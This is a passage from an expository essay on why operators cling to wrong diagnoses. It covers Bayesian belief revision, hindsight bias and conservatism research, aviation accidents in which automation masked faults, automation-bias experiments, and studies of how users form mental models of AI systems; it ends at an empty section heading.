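The figures that follow are invented. Suppose that when the flow drops in this plant, the cause is a stuck valve nine times out of ten and a failing pump the other time. The light then reads "open". It does so in 95% of pump failures, because the valve really is open, but also for 20% of stuck valves, because lights go wrong. Next, the operator cycles the valve, closing and reopening it from the panel, and the flow does not recover. Cycling fails to help with 30% of stuck valves and 95% of failing pumps. In 1,000 drops in flow, the numbers work out like this:

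| What the operator has observed | Stuck valves | Failing pumps | Chance that the valve is stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flow has dropped | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| The light also reads "open" | 180 | 95 | 65% |
| Cycling the valve also fails | 54 | 90 | 37% |

An operator who was 90% sure that the valve was at fault should be only 65% sure after one contrary sign. The valve is still the most likely diagnosis at that point, but the operator should look for another test. After a second contrary sign, the operator should no longer favour the valve.

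An operator who still blames the valve after seeing the light is reasoning correctly, but will be wrong in 95 cases out of 275. If investigators study only those 95 cases, in every one they will find an operator who saw the light indicate "open" and kept blaming the valve.

### Two ways to keep blaming the valve

An operator whose mental model leaves out the pump in effect assigns zero starting probability to the pump being the cause of a problem. Such an operator can follow Bayes's rule exactly and still never suspect the pump. Whoever trained the operator may be to blame.

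Such an operator could still notice that something was wrong, because a stuck valve should produce both signs together only 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3). Applying Bayes's rule would not reveal this, since the rule only compares the explanations already on the list. The operator has to check separately whether the evidence is unlikely under the favoured explanation and, if it is, look for one that is not on the list.

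The other way to keep blaming the valve is to suppose that a damaged cable has both made the light read "open" and kept the operator's commands from reaching the valve. Both signs are then just what a stuck valve would produce. Philosophers of science call an added assumption of this kind an auxiliary hypothesis. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, points out that every prediction rests on a central belief together with some auxiliary hypotheses, so a failed prediction shows only that something in the group is false. Probability theory can divide the blame. If *h* is the central belief, *a* is the auxiliary hypothesis and the observation *d* rules out only the two together, then

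P(*h* given *d*) = P(*h*) × (1 − P(*a* given *h*)) ÷ (1 − P(*a* given *h*) × P(*h*))

Here *h* is "the valve is stuck", with a probability of 0.9, and *a* is "the light works", with a probability of 0.8. When the light reads "open", the chance that the valve is stuck falls to 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ 0.28, or 64%. (The table has 65% because it allows for a few pump failures in which the light does not read "open".) If the light is equally likely to work under either diagnosis, the chance that it works falls much further, from 80% to 29%.

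So after one contrary sign, the operator's best guess is that the light is broken, although this sounds like an excuse. But it would be a mistake to remain 90% sure of the valve diagnosis. Even if the light is probably broken, the operator should be somewhat less confident in the diagnosis than before.

The same calculation applies to the damaged cable. If 5% of all drops in flow coincide with such a fault, and the earlier figures hold for the rest, the valve is still slightly the more likely explanation after both signs, at 51%. If only 1% do, the valve's probability falls to 41%. The result depends on how common such faults were before the operator needed one as an explanation. Even at 5%, the chance that the cable is damaged is only about 27% after both signs, so an operator who treats the damage as a fact and stops looking is making a mistake.

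Auxiliary hypotheses can also lead to discoveries. In 1845, Le Verrier and Adams worked out that an unseen planet could explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit that had seemed to contradict Newton's theory of gravity. Astronomers found Neptune the next year. Le Verrier later used the same method to explain Mercury's orbit, and died believing in Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. Only further observation distinguished the two cases, and an operator who suspects the cable should likewise have someone test it.

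Gershman concludes that resistance to contrary evidence does not by itself show irrationality, but leaves open whether people are rational in this way. People readily supply auxiliary hypotheses. *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data* describes an experiment in which 119 people formed a belief, received information that contradicted it and then had to explain the conflict.

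Some evidence also suggests that people adjust how much they discount bad news. In an experiment by Dorfman and colleagues that Gershman describes, participants chose between two mines in search of gold. Some knew that a bandit sometimes swapped the gold for rocks, and others knew that a tycoon sometimes swapped the rocks for gold. Participants rightly learned less from finding rocks when a bandit might have put them there. But they also showed a general bias towards good news, which the bandit does not explain.

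### What looks obvious afterwards

Investigators usually know how an accident ended when they judge what evidence was available and what it suggested. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) tested how knowing an outcome affects judgement. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some were first told which outcome had happened, although most of these students were told a false one. On average, they rated that outcome 10.8 percentage points more likely than students who were not told an outcome.

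Asking students to answer as if they did not know the outcome barely helped; the gap was still 9.2 points. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts students thought mattered. Those who had read that the British won gave more weight to a remark that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. An investigator could similarly come to believe that one reading among hundreds should have settled the question.

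Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, by Chen and colleagues with 890 participants, and two failed ones. The effect probably exists, but its size is less certain than the original paper suggests.

A related bias affects professionals who judge one another's work. Woods and colleagues describe a study in which anaesthetists rated the care in a set of cases. They judged identical care more harshly when they read that the patient had come to harm. Asking people to explain how other outcomes could have happened reduces hindsight bias more than warning them about it, which does little good.

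Even evidence on the panel may fit more than one fault. When a tube bursts in a nuclear plant's steam generator, radiation appears in a part of the plant that should have none, which normally identifies the fault early. But if a loss of power has disabled the radiation monitors, the crew has to rely on an abnormally high water level in one steam generator, which takes time to develop. Woods and colleagues report that crews took much longer to reach the diagnosis without the radiation signal, in both real and simulated accidents. The early readings available to the crew were consistent with several kinds of leak, though the rising water looks like an obvious clue to someone who knows that a tube burst.

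### Slow to learn or slow to trust

Laboratory experiments also suggest that people revise their beliefs too little. The right answer in these experiments is known in advance, which avoids the hindsight that can make an operator look more stubborn than they were. In the standard experiment, a bag contains either mostly red poker chips or mostly blue ones, in proportions that the participant knows. The experimenter draws chips one at a time, and after each draw the participant estimates the chance that the bag is the mostly red one. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments in which people usually moved their estimates less than Bayes's rule requires. Psychologists call this conservatism. In these experiments, conservatism stayed about the same as the chips accumulated and was weaker when each chip carried less information.

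The shortfall can be large. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) describes an early version with five students, who gave estimates of only 80% to 90% after draws that justified more than 99.9% certainty. Edwards had first found the effect in a task closer to an operator's work, which *Conservatism in complex probabilistic inference* (Phillips, Hays and Edwards, 1966) describes. Participants watched dots appear on a simulated radar display and judged which of four possible states was producing them. Switching to two bags of chips made the task much simpler and reduced the conservatism, but did not eliminate it. Letting people answer in odds, which have no upper limit, also helped only in part.

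Edwards found that most of the results fit a simple formula, in which people seemed to raise the strength of the evidence to a power below one. For two groups of students who answered in odds, the power was a little over 0.3. In the plant, the light and the failed cycling together favour the pump by about 15 to 1. Raised to the power 0.3, that shrinks to about 2.3 to 1, which would leave the operator 80% sure that the valve was at fault. An operator who underrates every piece of evidence could therefore keep the wrong diagnosis without being especially attached to it.

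People sometimes overreact to evidence, as Edwards's participants did when each observation was nearly worthless. Benjamin's review of the later research, *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, finds overwhelming evidence that people generally infer too little from what they observe. But people also underweight their starting odds. An operator who forgets that nine out of ten drops in flow come from a stuck valve will stop suspecting the valve too soon.

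A possible reply is that participants had reason to distrust the experimenter. Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, note that the draws in these experiments were often not random, because the experimenter could find a chip of a chosen colour by touch. They simulated a participant who believes that the experimenter reports a chip's true colour only 60% of the time. When 70% of the chips in a bag are the main colour, a chip of that colour should multiply the odds by 2.3, but for the simulated participant it multiplies them by less than 1.2. The simulation reproduced the main findings, including a shortfall that stays constant as more chips are drawn.

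The simulation had no new human participants, so it shows that distrust could produce conservatism but not that it did. The explanation also requires a lot of distrust. Edwards's participants treated bags with a 70–30 mix as if the mix were between 55–45 and 57–43. Distrust alone could explain this only if they believed that the experimenter misreported about a third of the chips. Corner and colleagues suggest testing the explanation directly by letting participants draw the chips themselves.

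Control room operators have more reason to distrust alarms, because they have seen many false ones. An alarm can change an operator's belief only as far as its record of hits and false alarms allows, however serious the fault it signals. If the light in the plant read "open" for half of all stuck valves, instead of a fifth, a stuck valve would still be the more likely explanation after both signs, at 60%. A poor record is a good reason to discount an instrument, but rarely a reason to ignore it. An alarm gives no information only if it sounds just as often without the fault as with it. Operators should therefore have some idea of how often a light is wrong before they dismiss it because it "always plays up".

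Caution may also protect people against errors in the calculation. *The importance of being conservative* (1978) argues that the assumptions behind such calculations often fail without the person knowing, which makes the results overconfident, and that conservatism compensates. The table for the plant assumes that the light and the cycling test fail independently. A damaged cable would break that assumption, and an operator who had never thought of the cable but revised a little less than the table implied would be closer to the truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* surveys a broader principle, defended by some philosophers, that people should not revise a belief without good reason. But that principle cannot excuse a fixated operator, who by definition has had an opportunity to revise.

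### Reasonable from where the operator stood

Nobody in a control room does these sums during an emergency, and it may be unfair to judge operators as if they could. Woods and colleagues argue that people act rationally given what they know, what they are attending to and what they are trying to achieve, which they call local rationality. Finding, interpreting and combining evidence takes time and effort, and the process keeps changing in the meantime. Even for a computer, the amount of computation in Bayesian inference can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Investigators should therefore work out why a belief made sense at the time before they criticise it.

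However, local rationality is too broad to serve as a defence of the operator, because almost any belief makes sense given what the person happened to notice. This includes the belief of an operator who never looked at the light. Woods and colleagues accept that some assessments are clearly wrong, but they want anyone who calls an assessment wrong to state the standard they are using.

Whether something counts as a mistake can depend on the standard used to judge it. In one flight-simulator study, the researchers planned for a fuel problem to shut down an engine. One flight engineer, who knew that a fuel gauge was out of order, prevented the failure by not following the prescribed procedure for feeding fuel to the engines. This was an error under the rules, but it showed good foresight given what the engineer was guarding against.

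Blame after the event can also leave operators with no safe choice. Studies of nuclear crews found that some followed written procedures after the situation had changed, while others saw that the procedures did not fit but adapted them badly. Woods and colleagues point out that operators blamed for both kinds of failure are in a double bind. The same applies to diagnosis. Some of Rudolph's trainee anaesthetists failed by fixating on one diagnosis, and more failed by jumping between diagnoses. In the plant, operators who stay with the valve after seeing the light are wrong in 95 cases out of 275, while those who switch to the pump are wrong in 180. A manager who punished everyone who wrongly stayed with the valve would push operators towards switching to the pump, which is wrong nearly twice as often.

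### A test for calling it an error

A fair test starts by fixing a moment and setting aside everything that happened later. Anyone who wants to call the operator's belief an error at that moment should be able to answer five questions:

1. What had the operator seen, or had reason and time to look at?
2. How likely was each observation under the operator's belief, and how likely under the rival? The instrument's past record should settle this, not the outcome of the accident.
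3. Do comparable operators who don't know the outcome think of the rival when they see the same information?
4. Starting from how common each fault is, and counting signs with a shared cause only once, does the evidence favour the rival?
5. Does the answer survive reasonable changes to the numbers?

If the evidence clearly favours the rival diagnosis, keeping the old belief was an error. If small changes in the numbers would change which one it favours, the operator made a judgement call. An operator may also have been right to favour a diagnosis but too sure of it, and the test should treat that as a separate error.

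A crew can pass this test without finding the real problem. Woods and colleagues describe a 1991 flight in which a fire broke out at one wing of an airliner as it climbed at night in bad weather. The pilots received 54 warning messages, many of them conflicting, and suspected an engine that was working normally. They landed safely, and learned of the fire from air traffic control only as the aircraft slowed on the runway. Their belief was false, but nothing in the cockpit had indicated a fire, so on this evidence their failure to suspect one was not a mistake.

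A hospital case in Cook and Woods (1994), *Operating at the Sharp End*, is harder to decide. An elderly patient needed emergency surgery for a blood clot in the arm. The patient showed signs of heart failure, which often means too much fluid in the bloodstream, and the anaesthetist apparently assumed there was too much. But the patient also had very high blood sugar and had received a drug that removes fluid, both of which pointed to too little. The patient had a heart attack around the time of the operation and survived. Anaesthetists who reviewed the case thought the signs should have raised doubts about the fluid level.

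The contrary evidence was available and favoured the rival belief, which an anaesthetist could be expected to think of. It is less clear whether this evidence outweighed the signs of heart failure, because the reviewers already knew about the heart attack, which might have happened whatever the anaesthetist did. Settling the question would require giving the same chart to anaesthetists who do not know how the case ended.

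## How automation hides the evidence operators need

To judge whether an operator was wrong to keep a belief, an investigator first needs to know what the operator could see, which depends partly on the automation. The automation may correct for a fault so well that the readings barely change, or a warning may stop while the danger is growing. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve's indicator light showed only that the signal to close had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. Operators in these situations can look stubborn to an investigator when they had little evidence against their belief.

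### An autopilot that made up for a failing engine

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine stopped responding to the throttle, then failed completely about a minute and a half later. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs how the crew then lost control.

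With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to swing and roll to the right. Pilots normally correct this with the rudder, but this autopilot could not move the rudder. It kept the wings level by turning the control wheel further to the left, eventually to about 23 degrees. For roughly three minutes, the attitude indicator, which shows whether an aircraft is banking, read level or almost level, and the heading drifted by only about 4 degrees. Apart from the falling airspeed, only the position of the wheel showed that things were getting worse. The captain did not regularly look at the wheel, and his hands were not on it.

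For those three minutes, the autopilot kept the wings level, which is normally evidence that an aircraft is under control, even as it was losing control of the aircraft. The crew therefore could not tell from that reading whether the aircraft was safe or in trouble. Bainbridge had described this danger two years earlier, warning that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting each change until the trend is beyond control.

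The captain concentrated on the airspeed. He disconnected the autopilot 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the loss of thrust began to take effect. By then the aircraft had banked more than 45 degrees to the right. It fell into cloud, and he regained control only at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board suffered serious injuries.

The autopilot only partly explains the accident. The attitude indicator, right beside the airspeed indicator the captain was watching, showed the bank for about the last 20 seconds before he disconnected the autopilot. The training manual's procedure after an engine failure was also to disengage the autopilot and trim the rudder. The NTSB gave the captain's preoccupation and poor monitoring as the probable cause, and his reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

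During the fall, the crew also rejected or missed available evidence. The pilots thought their attitude indicators had failed, although all three instruments agreed. The flight engineer concluded that the other three engines had stopped, because their gauges read low and did not respond when he moved the throttles. The engines were only idling, and engines accelerate slowly at high altitude. The aircraft still had electrical power, which should have made him doubt his conclusion, but the electrical panel was off to his right and the force of the dive had pinned him down.

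### A warning that stopped as the danger grew

Early on 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose and climbed until the Airbus A330 stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the crew never did so for long enough. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

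A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. It then stopped, although the stall was getting deeper, because the measured speed had fallen below 60 knots and the aircraft's computers ignored the angle of the wings to the air below that speed. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid again and the warning came back. Silence would normally be evidence against a stall, but here the warning was silent in the deepest part of the stall and sounded when the pilots began to respond correctly. Flying magazine reported that the investigators recommended a review of how the warning works at very low speeds.

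The gap in the warning can't explain why the pilots did not respond during the first 54 seconds. The French official inquiry, BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), suggests several reasons. Brief stall warnings just after the autopilot disconnected may have made the later one seem false. Another alarm had sounded for 34 of the preceding 46 seconds, so the pilots may not have picked out the new one. The flight director, a pair of bars that guide the pilot's steering, had disappeared and then returned with an instruction to raise the nose. The computer's messages listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, but not the cause, which was that the system had rejected its own speed measurements.

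The co-pilot's mental model may also have misled him. In normal operation, the A330's computers prevent a pilot from stalling it, but the loss of reliable speed readings had removed this protection. The BEA thinks he may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall. Normal flying would never have contradicted that belief, just as an operator whose pump always runs never discovers that their mental model leaves the pump out.

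It is less clear that he was fixated on a diagnosis. Some of his actions suited an aircraft flying too fast and others suited a stall, and his colleague told the captain that they did not understand what was happening. The BEA inferred much of this from recorded voices and control movements, and presents many of its explanations only as possibilities.

### A function the pilots had never heard of

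In October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The sensor was faulty, so MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not described the function in the pilots' manuals.

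In the 737 MAX crashes, the crews could feel the nose drop and see the wheel that adjusts the tail turning by itself. They had plenty of contrary evidence, but their mental model included nothing that could cause what they felt and saw. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, counts these crashes among cases in which automation behaves unexpectedly because the person's mental model differs from its actual logic.

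In a 1997 handbook chapter, Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings discussed automation surprises, in which an automated system does something its operator did not expect or does not do something the operator did expect. A surprised operator knows that an expectation has failed, whereas a fixated one has missed the failure or explained it away. A surprise gives the operator a chance to revise a belief, but it can end in fixation if the operator settles on a wrong explanation and keeps it.

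### Losing practice

Automation can also make evidence harder to interpret by eroding the operator's skills. Bainbridge points out that physical skills deteriorate without practice, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. If such an operator takes over, makes a correction and sees the readings swing too far, the cause could be a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction. A practised operator would have much stronger reason to attribute the same swing to a fault.

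Knowledge of the plant fades in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need time to build a picture of the plant's current state. Those who controlled plants manually sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly takes over from automation has to make decisions without that preparation.

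Monitoring is difficult too. Bainbridge cites experiments by Mackworth in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is impossible. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they rarely see anything go wrong.

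These arguments draw on other people's studies, and a later experiment only partly supports them. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. After two hours with a computer that diagnosed faults for them, the students could still diagnose faults by themselves, and did so faster than before. Only those whose computer had also carried out the repairs got slightly worse at keeping the system stable by hand. Because the experiment lasted only an afternoon, it is a poor test of what happens over years.

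### Accepting the machine's diagnosis

Complacency, in this field, means monitoring or checking an automated system too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without properly weighing other available information. In the pump-and-valve plant, a complacent operator does not look at the flow gauge because the automation has always kept the flow steady. An operator with automation bias goes off to free the valve because a computer has diagnosed it as stuck. Accepting that diagnosis takes only a moment and may give the operator a first belief about the fault, whereas fixation requires a belief that lasts through opportunities to revise it. Either complacency or automation bias can lead to fixation, for example if the operator keeps the computer's diagnosis after the valve turns out to be open.

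The life-support experiment tested automation bias directly. Fourteen students worked without help. The other 42 had a computer that diagnosed each fault and, in some groups, also recommended a repair or carried one out. The experimenters warned them that the computer was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. After 18 correct diagnoses in a row, the computer gave a wrong one.

| Help from the computer | Students who got the last fault wrong |
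|---|---|
| None | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and automatic repair | 5 of 14 |

After 18 correct diagnoses, the students had good reason to trust the computer. But the readings clearly contradicted its last diagnosis, and nearly all the students without a computer worked out the real fault from the same readings.

Complacency explains only some of these errors. Of the 18 students who accepted the computer's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Those 11 spent no longer on each reading than they had when the computer was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the 11 had looked at the readings without taking them in.

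In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation immediately after the computer's error and asked each student what they had seen. Eleven students had accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not checked everything, and four had checked but could not correctly recall the readings. Three of those four remembered a flow as normal, as it would have been if the computer had been right. The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted the computer but followed it anyway. The numbers are small, but the results suggest that adding a gauge may not help an operator who already believes the machine's answer.

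Professional pilots can make similar errors. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 simulator experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots a computer aid for handling ice on the aircraft. When the aid was wrong, the pilots did worse than they had without one, although they could feel that the aircraft's behaviour did not match the aid's advice.

### What people learn from automation that works

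The second life-support experiment suggests that when automation runs smoothly, operators come to trust it more without discovering its limits. Students who had never seen the computer fail trusted it more as it went on giving correct diagnoses. When it did fail, 9 of these 44 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had already seen it fail once. Over four half-hour blocks, the students who had seen the early failure also checked 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others, and they kept checking even after their trust had partly recovered.

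Moray's theory of simplified models would predict this, since a single failure shows what the computer does with a fault it can't diagnose, which a run of correct diagnoses does not. The students may still not have understood how the computer worked, because a person can learn to check a machine without learning why it fails.

Wickens also argues that the more automation does, the worse the effects when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. In one experiment, people steered a simulated robot arm by hand without help, by hand with a line on the screen showing the best path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. The autopilot gave the best results while the path was correct. On the seventh trial, the experimenters supplied wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table. People using the autopilot then did worst, while those who had the line but steered by hand did only slightly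 worse than people with no automation.

In the life-support experiment, by contrast, students whose computer also made the repairs accepted the wrong diagnosis no more often than the others. This may be because all three versions of the computer gave the same diagnosis, whereas the autopilot took over the movement that would otherwise have kept people watching the arm. Wickens also reports that when a meta-analysis pooled the results of many experiments, more automation reduced people's awareness of the situation. The effect was statistically significant but weak.

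### Displays that show what a process should be doing

Engineers working with simulated plants have tried to design displays that reveal the evidence operators need. One approach, ecological interface design, shows the functions of a process and the physical laws that govern it as well as its components. Vicente (1992), in *Memory recall in a process control system*, tested such a display on a simulation in which two pumps feed two heated tanks through a network of valves.

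A conventional display gave the settings of the pumps, valves and heaters, along with the temperature and volume of water in each tank. The new display added the flows and showed whether the water and energy entering each tank balanced what was leaving. For water, the rule is simple:

change in volume = water in − water out

Suppose 8 litres a minute flow into a tank and 5 flow out. The volume should rise by 3 litres a minute. If it rises by only 1, 2 litres a minute are going somewhere the instruments do not measure, and the tank may be leaking. The display showed the balance as a funnel, with the inflow at the top and the outflow at the bottom, and the slope of its side showed which way the level should move. An operator could notice that the level was not moving as it should without first suspecting a leak.

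Vicente showed both displays to 24 graduate students, half of them engineers and half from outside science and engineering. They watched sequences of 25 to 30 seconds, then had to recall the readings and diagnose any fault. The new display led to clearly better diagnoses. It helped students tell real behaviour from physically impossible behaviour, tell a fault from normal running, and name the particular fault. The engineers did not gain significantly more than the others.

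However, the new display had 34 variables and the old one 16, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the arrangement from that of the extra information. The students also only watched the simulation. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a more realistic test, in which people ran a later version of the simulation for six months, including start-ups, shutdowns and unfamiliar faults. Those with the functional display detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them sooner than those with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments, although individuals differed substantially.

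Both experiments used the same small simulated process. In *Ecological Interface Design for the Condenser Subsystems of a Boiling Water Reactor*, which covers a similar display for a nuclear plant, Lau and Jamieson describe evidence of benefits in industrial settings as "in short supply". Bainbridge also pointed out that people remember information better when they have had to think about it, so a display that makes everything obvious might leave operators knowing less about the process when the display fails.

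Some evidence comes from outside process plants. Wickens describes experiments with 48 people experienced in air traffic control, who used a computer that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. After a run of good advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought an aircraft too close to another one. Half the participants had an extra display with a side view of the aircraft's heights, and their performance suffered much less from this first failure. The extra display showed the information behind the advice, so they could see where the manoeuvre would lead. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) have applied ecological interface design to the same problem, helping controllers diagnose faults in automated advice.

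After the Air France crash, the BEA similarly suggested that showing pilots the angle of the wings to the air, the aircraft's energy and its safe limits would probably help them make sense of a stall warning. But an aircraft's energy depends partly on its speed, and the speed measurement had failed. If a sensor feeding a functional display fails, the balance no longer adds up, and the operator still has to work out whether the process or the sensor is at fault.

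### Crews who coped with the same displays

One objection to blaming displays is that other operators with similar displays avoided serious trouble. The China Airlines engine had lost thrust on two flights in the preceding four days, and both crews continued safely to their destinations. The NTSB took this as proof that the crew of Flight 006 had enough time to react. In the life-support experiment, 24 of the 42 students with a computer rejected its wrong diagnosis. Derivan's crew at Davis-Besse found their open relief valve in about 20 minutes.

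These cases show that the displays did not make error inevitable, but they may still have made it more likely. In the life-support experiment, 57% of the students with a computer diagnosed the last fault correctly, compared with 93% of those without one.

A safe landing is also weak evidence that a crew understood the problem. When the BEA studied earlier flights on which the speed readings had failed, it found that those crews had also tended to treat the stall warning as false. They survived because they kept the aircraft's speed, attitude and thrust roughly unchanged, which a crew can do without diagnosing the problem correctly.

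The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They knew nothing of MCAS either, but with a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that was moving the tail and flew on to Jakarta by hand. This solved the immediate problem, but they did not know its cause. Their written report listed several warnings but did not mention switching off the motor, so the next morning's crew could not learn from it what had worked.

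## How users' mental models of AI systems form and persist

Some pilots and plant operators hold wrong beliefs about the systems they supervise, even after training on them. Most people who use an AI system get no such training, so they work out what it does and when it fails from the outputs they happen to see.

### Eight office workers and a door display

Tullio and colleagues studied this process in a university's human resources department. They built a system that estimated whether a manager could be interrupted. Screens outside four managers' offices showed the estimate as a colour between green (interruptible) and red (not interruptible). The researchers studied the managers' staff, who knew nothing about programming or machine learning. Nine joined and eight stayed for all six weeks.

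Before the study, a program had prompted each manager once an hour for three months to report how interruptible they were. It also recorded typing, mouse movements, open windows, nearby wireless access points and sound. It used these records to build a statistical model of each manager, which matched the manager's own answers 94% to 98% of the time. The program could not detect whether the manager was in the room or whether the door was shut, the cues that staff normally relied on.

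The researchers interviewed each worker five times, once before the screens went up and then about once a week. They asked which inputs the system used, which mattered most and how it turned them into a colour. The answers fell into four groups:

| Mental model | Where the worker thought the colour came from | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | The computer goes through a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the manager is on the phone. | 2 |
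| Prioritised cases | The computer works out what the manager is doing and looks up how important that activity is. | 2 |
| Similarity to average | The computer compares the current levels of typing, sound and so on with the manager's usual levels. | 3 |
| Remote control | The manager sets the colour by hand. | 1 |

The model based on averages was the closest to the truth.

Workers' beliefs about the inputs changed during the study. They named fewer inputs as the weeks passed but still got about two right. Their lists became more accurate because they dropped wrong guesses, though they sometimes dropped a guess for a poor reason. One worker correctly ruled out cameras, but only because they seemed "too Big Brother". Another wrongly ruled out sound because the display had not changed after she talked with her manager in the office.

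Beliefs about how the system combined its inputs hardly changed. When a display did something odd, workers tended to add a special case to their existing beliefs. One worker saw a display switch quickly between several colours and decided that the system had a "confused" state. In Chinn and Brewer's terms, this is a peripheral change.

Half the workers also saw a feature explanation, which lists the inputs that mattered most for one output. Up to three inputs appeared below the colour, with a phrase such as "talking detected". The explanations made no measurable difference to how many inputs workers identified correctly, and seemed unrelated to which kind of mental model workers held. Two of the three workers with the most accurate model had never seen the explanations. A week later, workers had nearly always stopped mentioning the inputs they had learned of from the display, except for sound.

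Tullio and colleagues suspect this feedback was too low-level, because it named inputs without showing how the system combined them or what it had learned from the training period. That is plausible, but each group had about four workers, so the study could have missed all but a very large benefit.

### The manager's remote control

The worker who thought managers set the colour by hand kept this belief throughout the study. When the interviewer asked why a display might be red while the manager was free, the worker suggested that the manager had finished what she was doing but "hadn't hit the key". This worker was in the group that saw the features, and thought they were the manager's justification for the colour, meant to help visitors decide whether to respect it.

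The belief was understandable because the office already had ceramic door tags, green on one side and red on the other, which people turned by hand. The researchers had based their display on these tags. The worker also doubted that a computer could judge whether someone was interruptible.

A red screen outside a free manager's office was weak evidence against this belief, because either a forgetful manager or an inaccurate program could have caused it. Rapid switching between colours would have been much stronger evidence, since few managers would keep pressing a key like that. Another worker saw this happen, but this one may not have. Comparing notes might have helped, but the workers rarely discussed the system, and some worried that doing so would be cheating.

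Later writers have made the finding sound more general. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) summarise the study by Tullio and colleagues as finding that users facing contradictory evidence "often tried to fit it into their existing mental model". Tullio and colleagues describe flawed beliefs as surprisingly robust, but document only one clear case in detail. The other workers kept the same kind of model from week to week, perhaps because they saw little that contradicted it. For example, a model based on rules and one based on averages both predict a red screen when the manager is on the phone.

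The interviews are also open to doubt. Tullio and colleagues take the stable answers as a sign that their method was reliable, because workers had to describe the whole model each time. But workers who remembered their previous answer would have been just as consistent. Several also said they had little confidence in their models, which is one reason the researchers doubted that Moray's theory, developed for experts, applied to them. The workers also had little need to understand the system correctly. Respondents reported relying on the display to decide whether to interrupt in only nine of the 43 surveys completed at the doors.

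### First impressions

The office workers encountered the system's mistakes in no planned order. Nourani, Roy and colleagues controlled the order in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (2021) to see whether early mistakes had a lasting effect. Participants had to decide whether cooks in videos were following a set of kitchen policies, using an AI tool that searched the videos for particular actions and ingredients. Everyone checked the same policies, but some started with those the tool handled well and others with those it handled badly.

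People who first saw the tool's strengths formed a more accurate idea of what it could do, but they made more errors because they relied too much on its answers. Those who first saw its weaknesses relied more on themselves and made fewer errors, but they underestimated the tool. Someone can therefore know a system's strengths well and still use it badly, because deciding when to check an answer requires knowing where the system fails.

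If two people see the same evidence in different orders, they should normally reach the same conclusion. But these participants chose which searches to run and which videos to inspect, so they did not all see the same evidence. A person with a bad first impression may use the tool less and miss its later successes.

Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, removed this choice in two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants had six seconds to confirm or move a box that an AI system had supposedly drawn around a face in a blurred photograph. In the first experiment, the system was right 60% of the time overall. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed the same for a third. The order had a small effect on how closely people followed the system, and no effect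 on how accurate or trustworthy they rated it.

In the second experiment, the system's accuracy varied between groups during the first session. Participants then believed that the researchers had updated the system, and the first session did not affect how closely they followed it in the second session.

These results suggest that first impressions matter less than the cooking study implied, at least when people can judge each answer for themselves. Even in a blurred photograph, participants could usually see whether the box was in the right place. A person who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often can't judge the answer, and may rely instead on a general impression of how good the system is.

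### Guessing from one answer to the next

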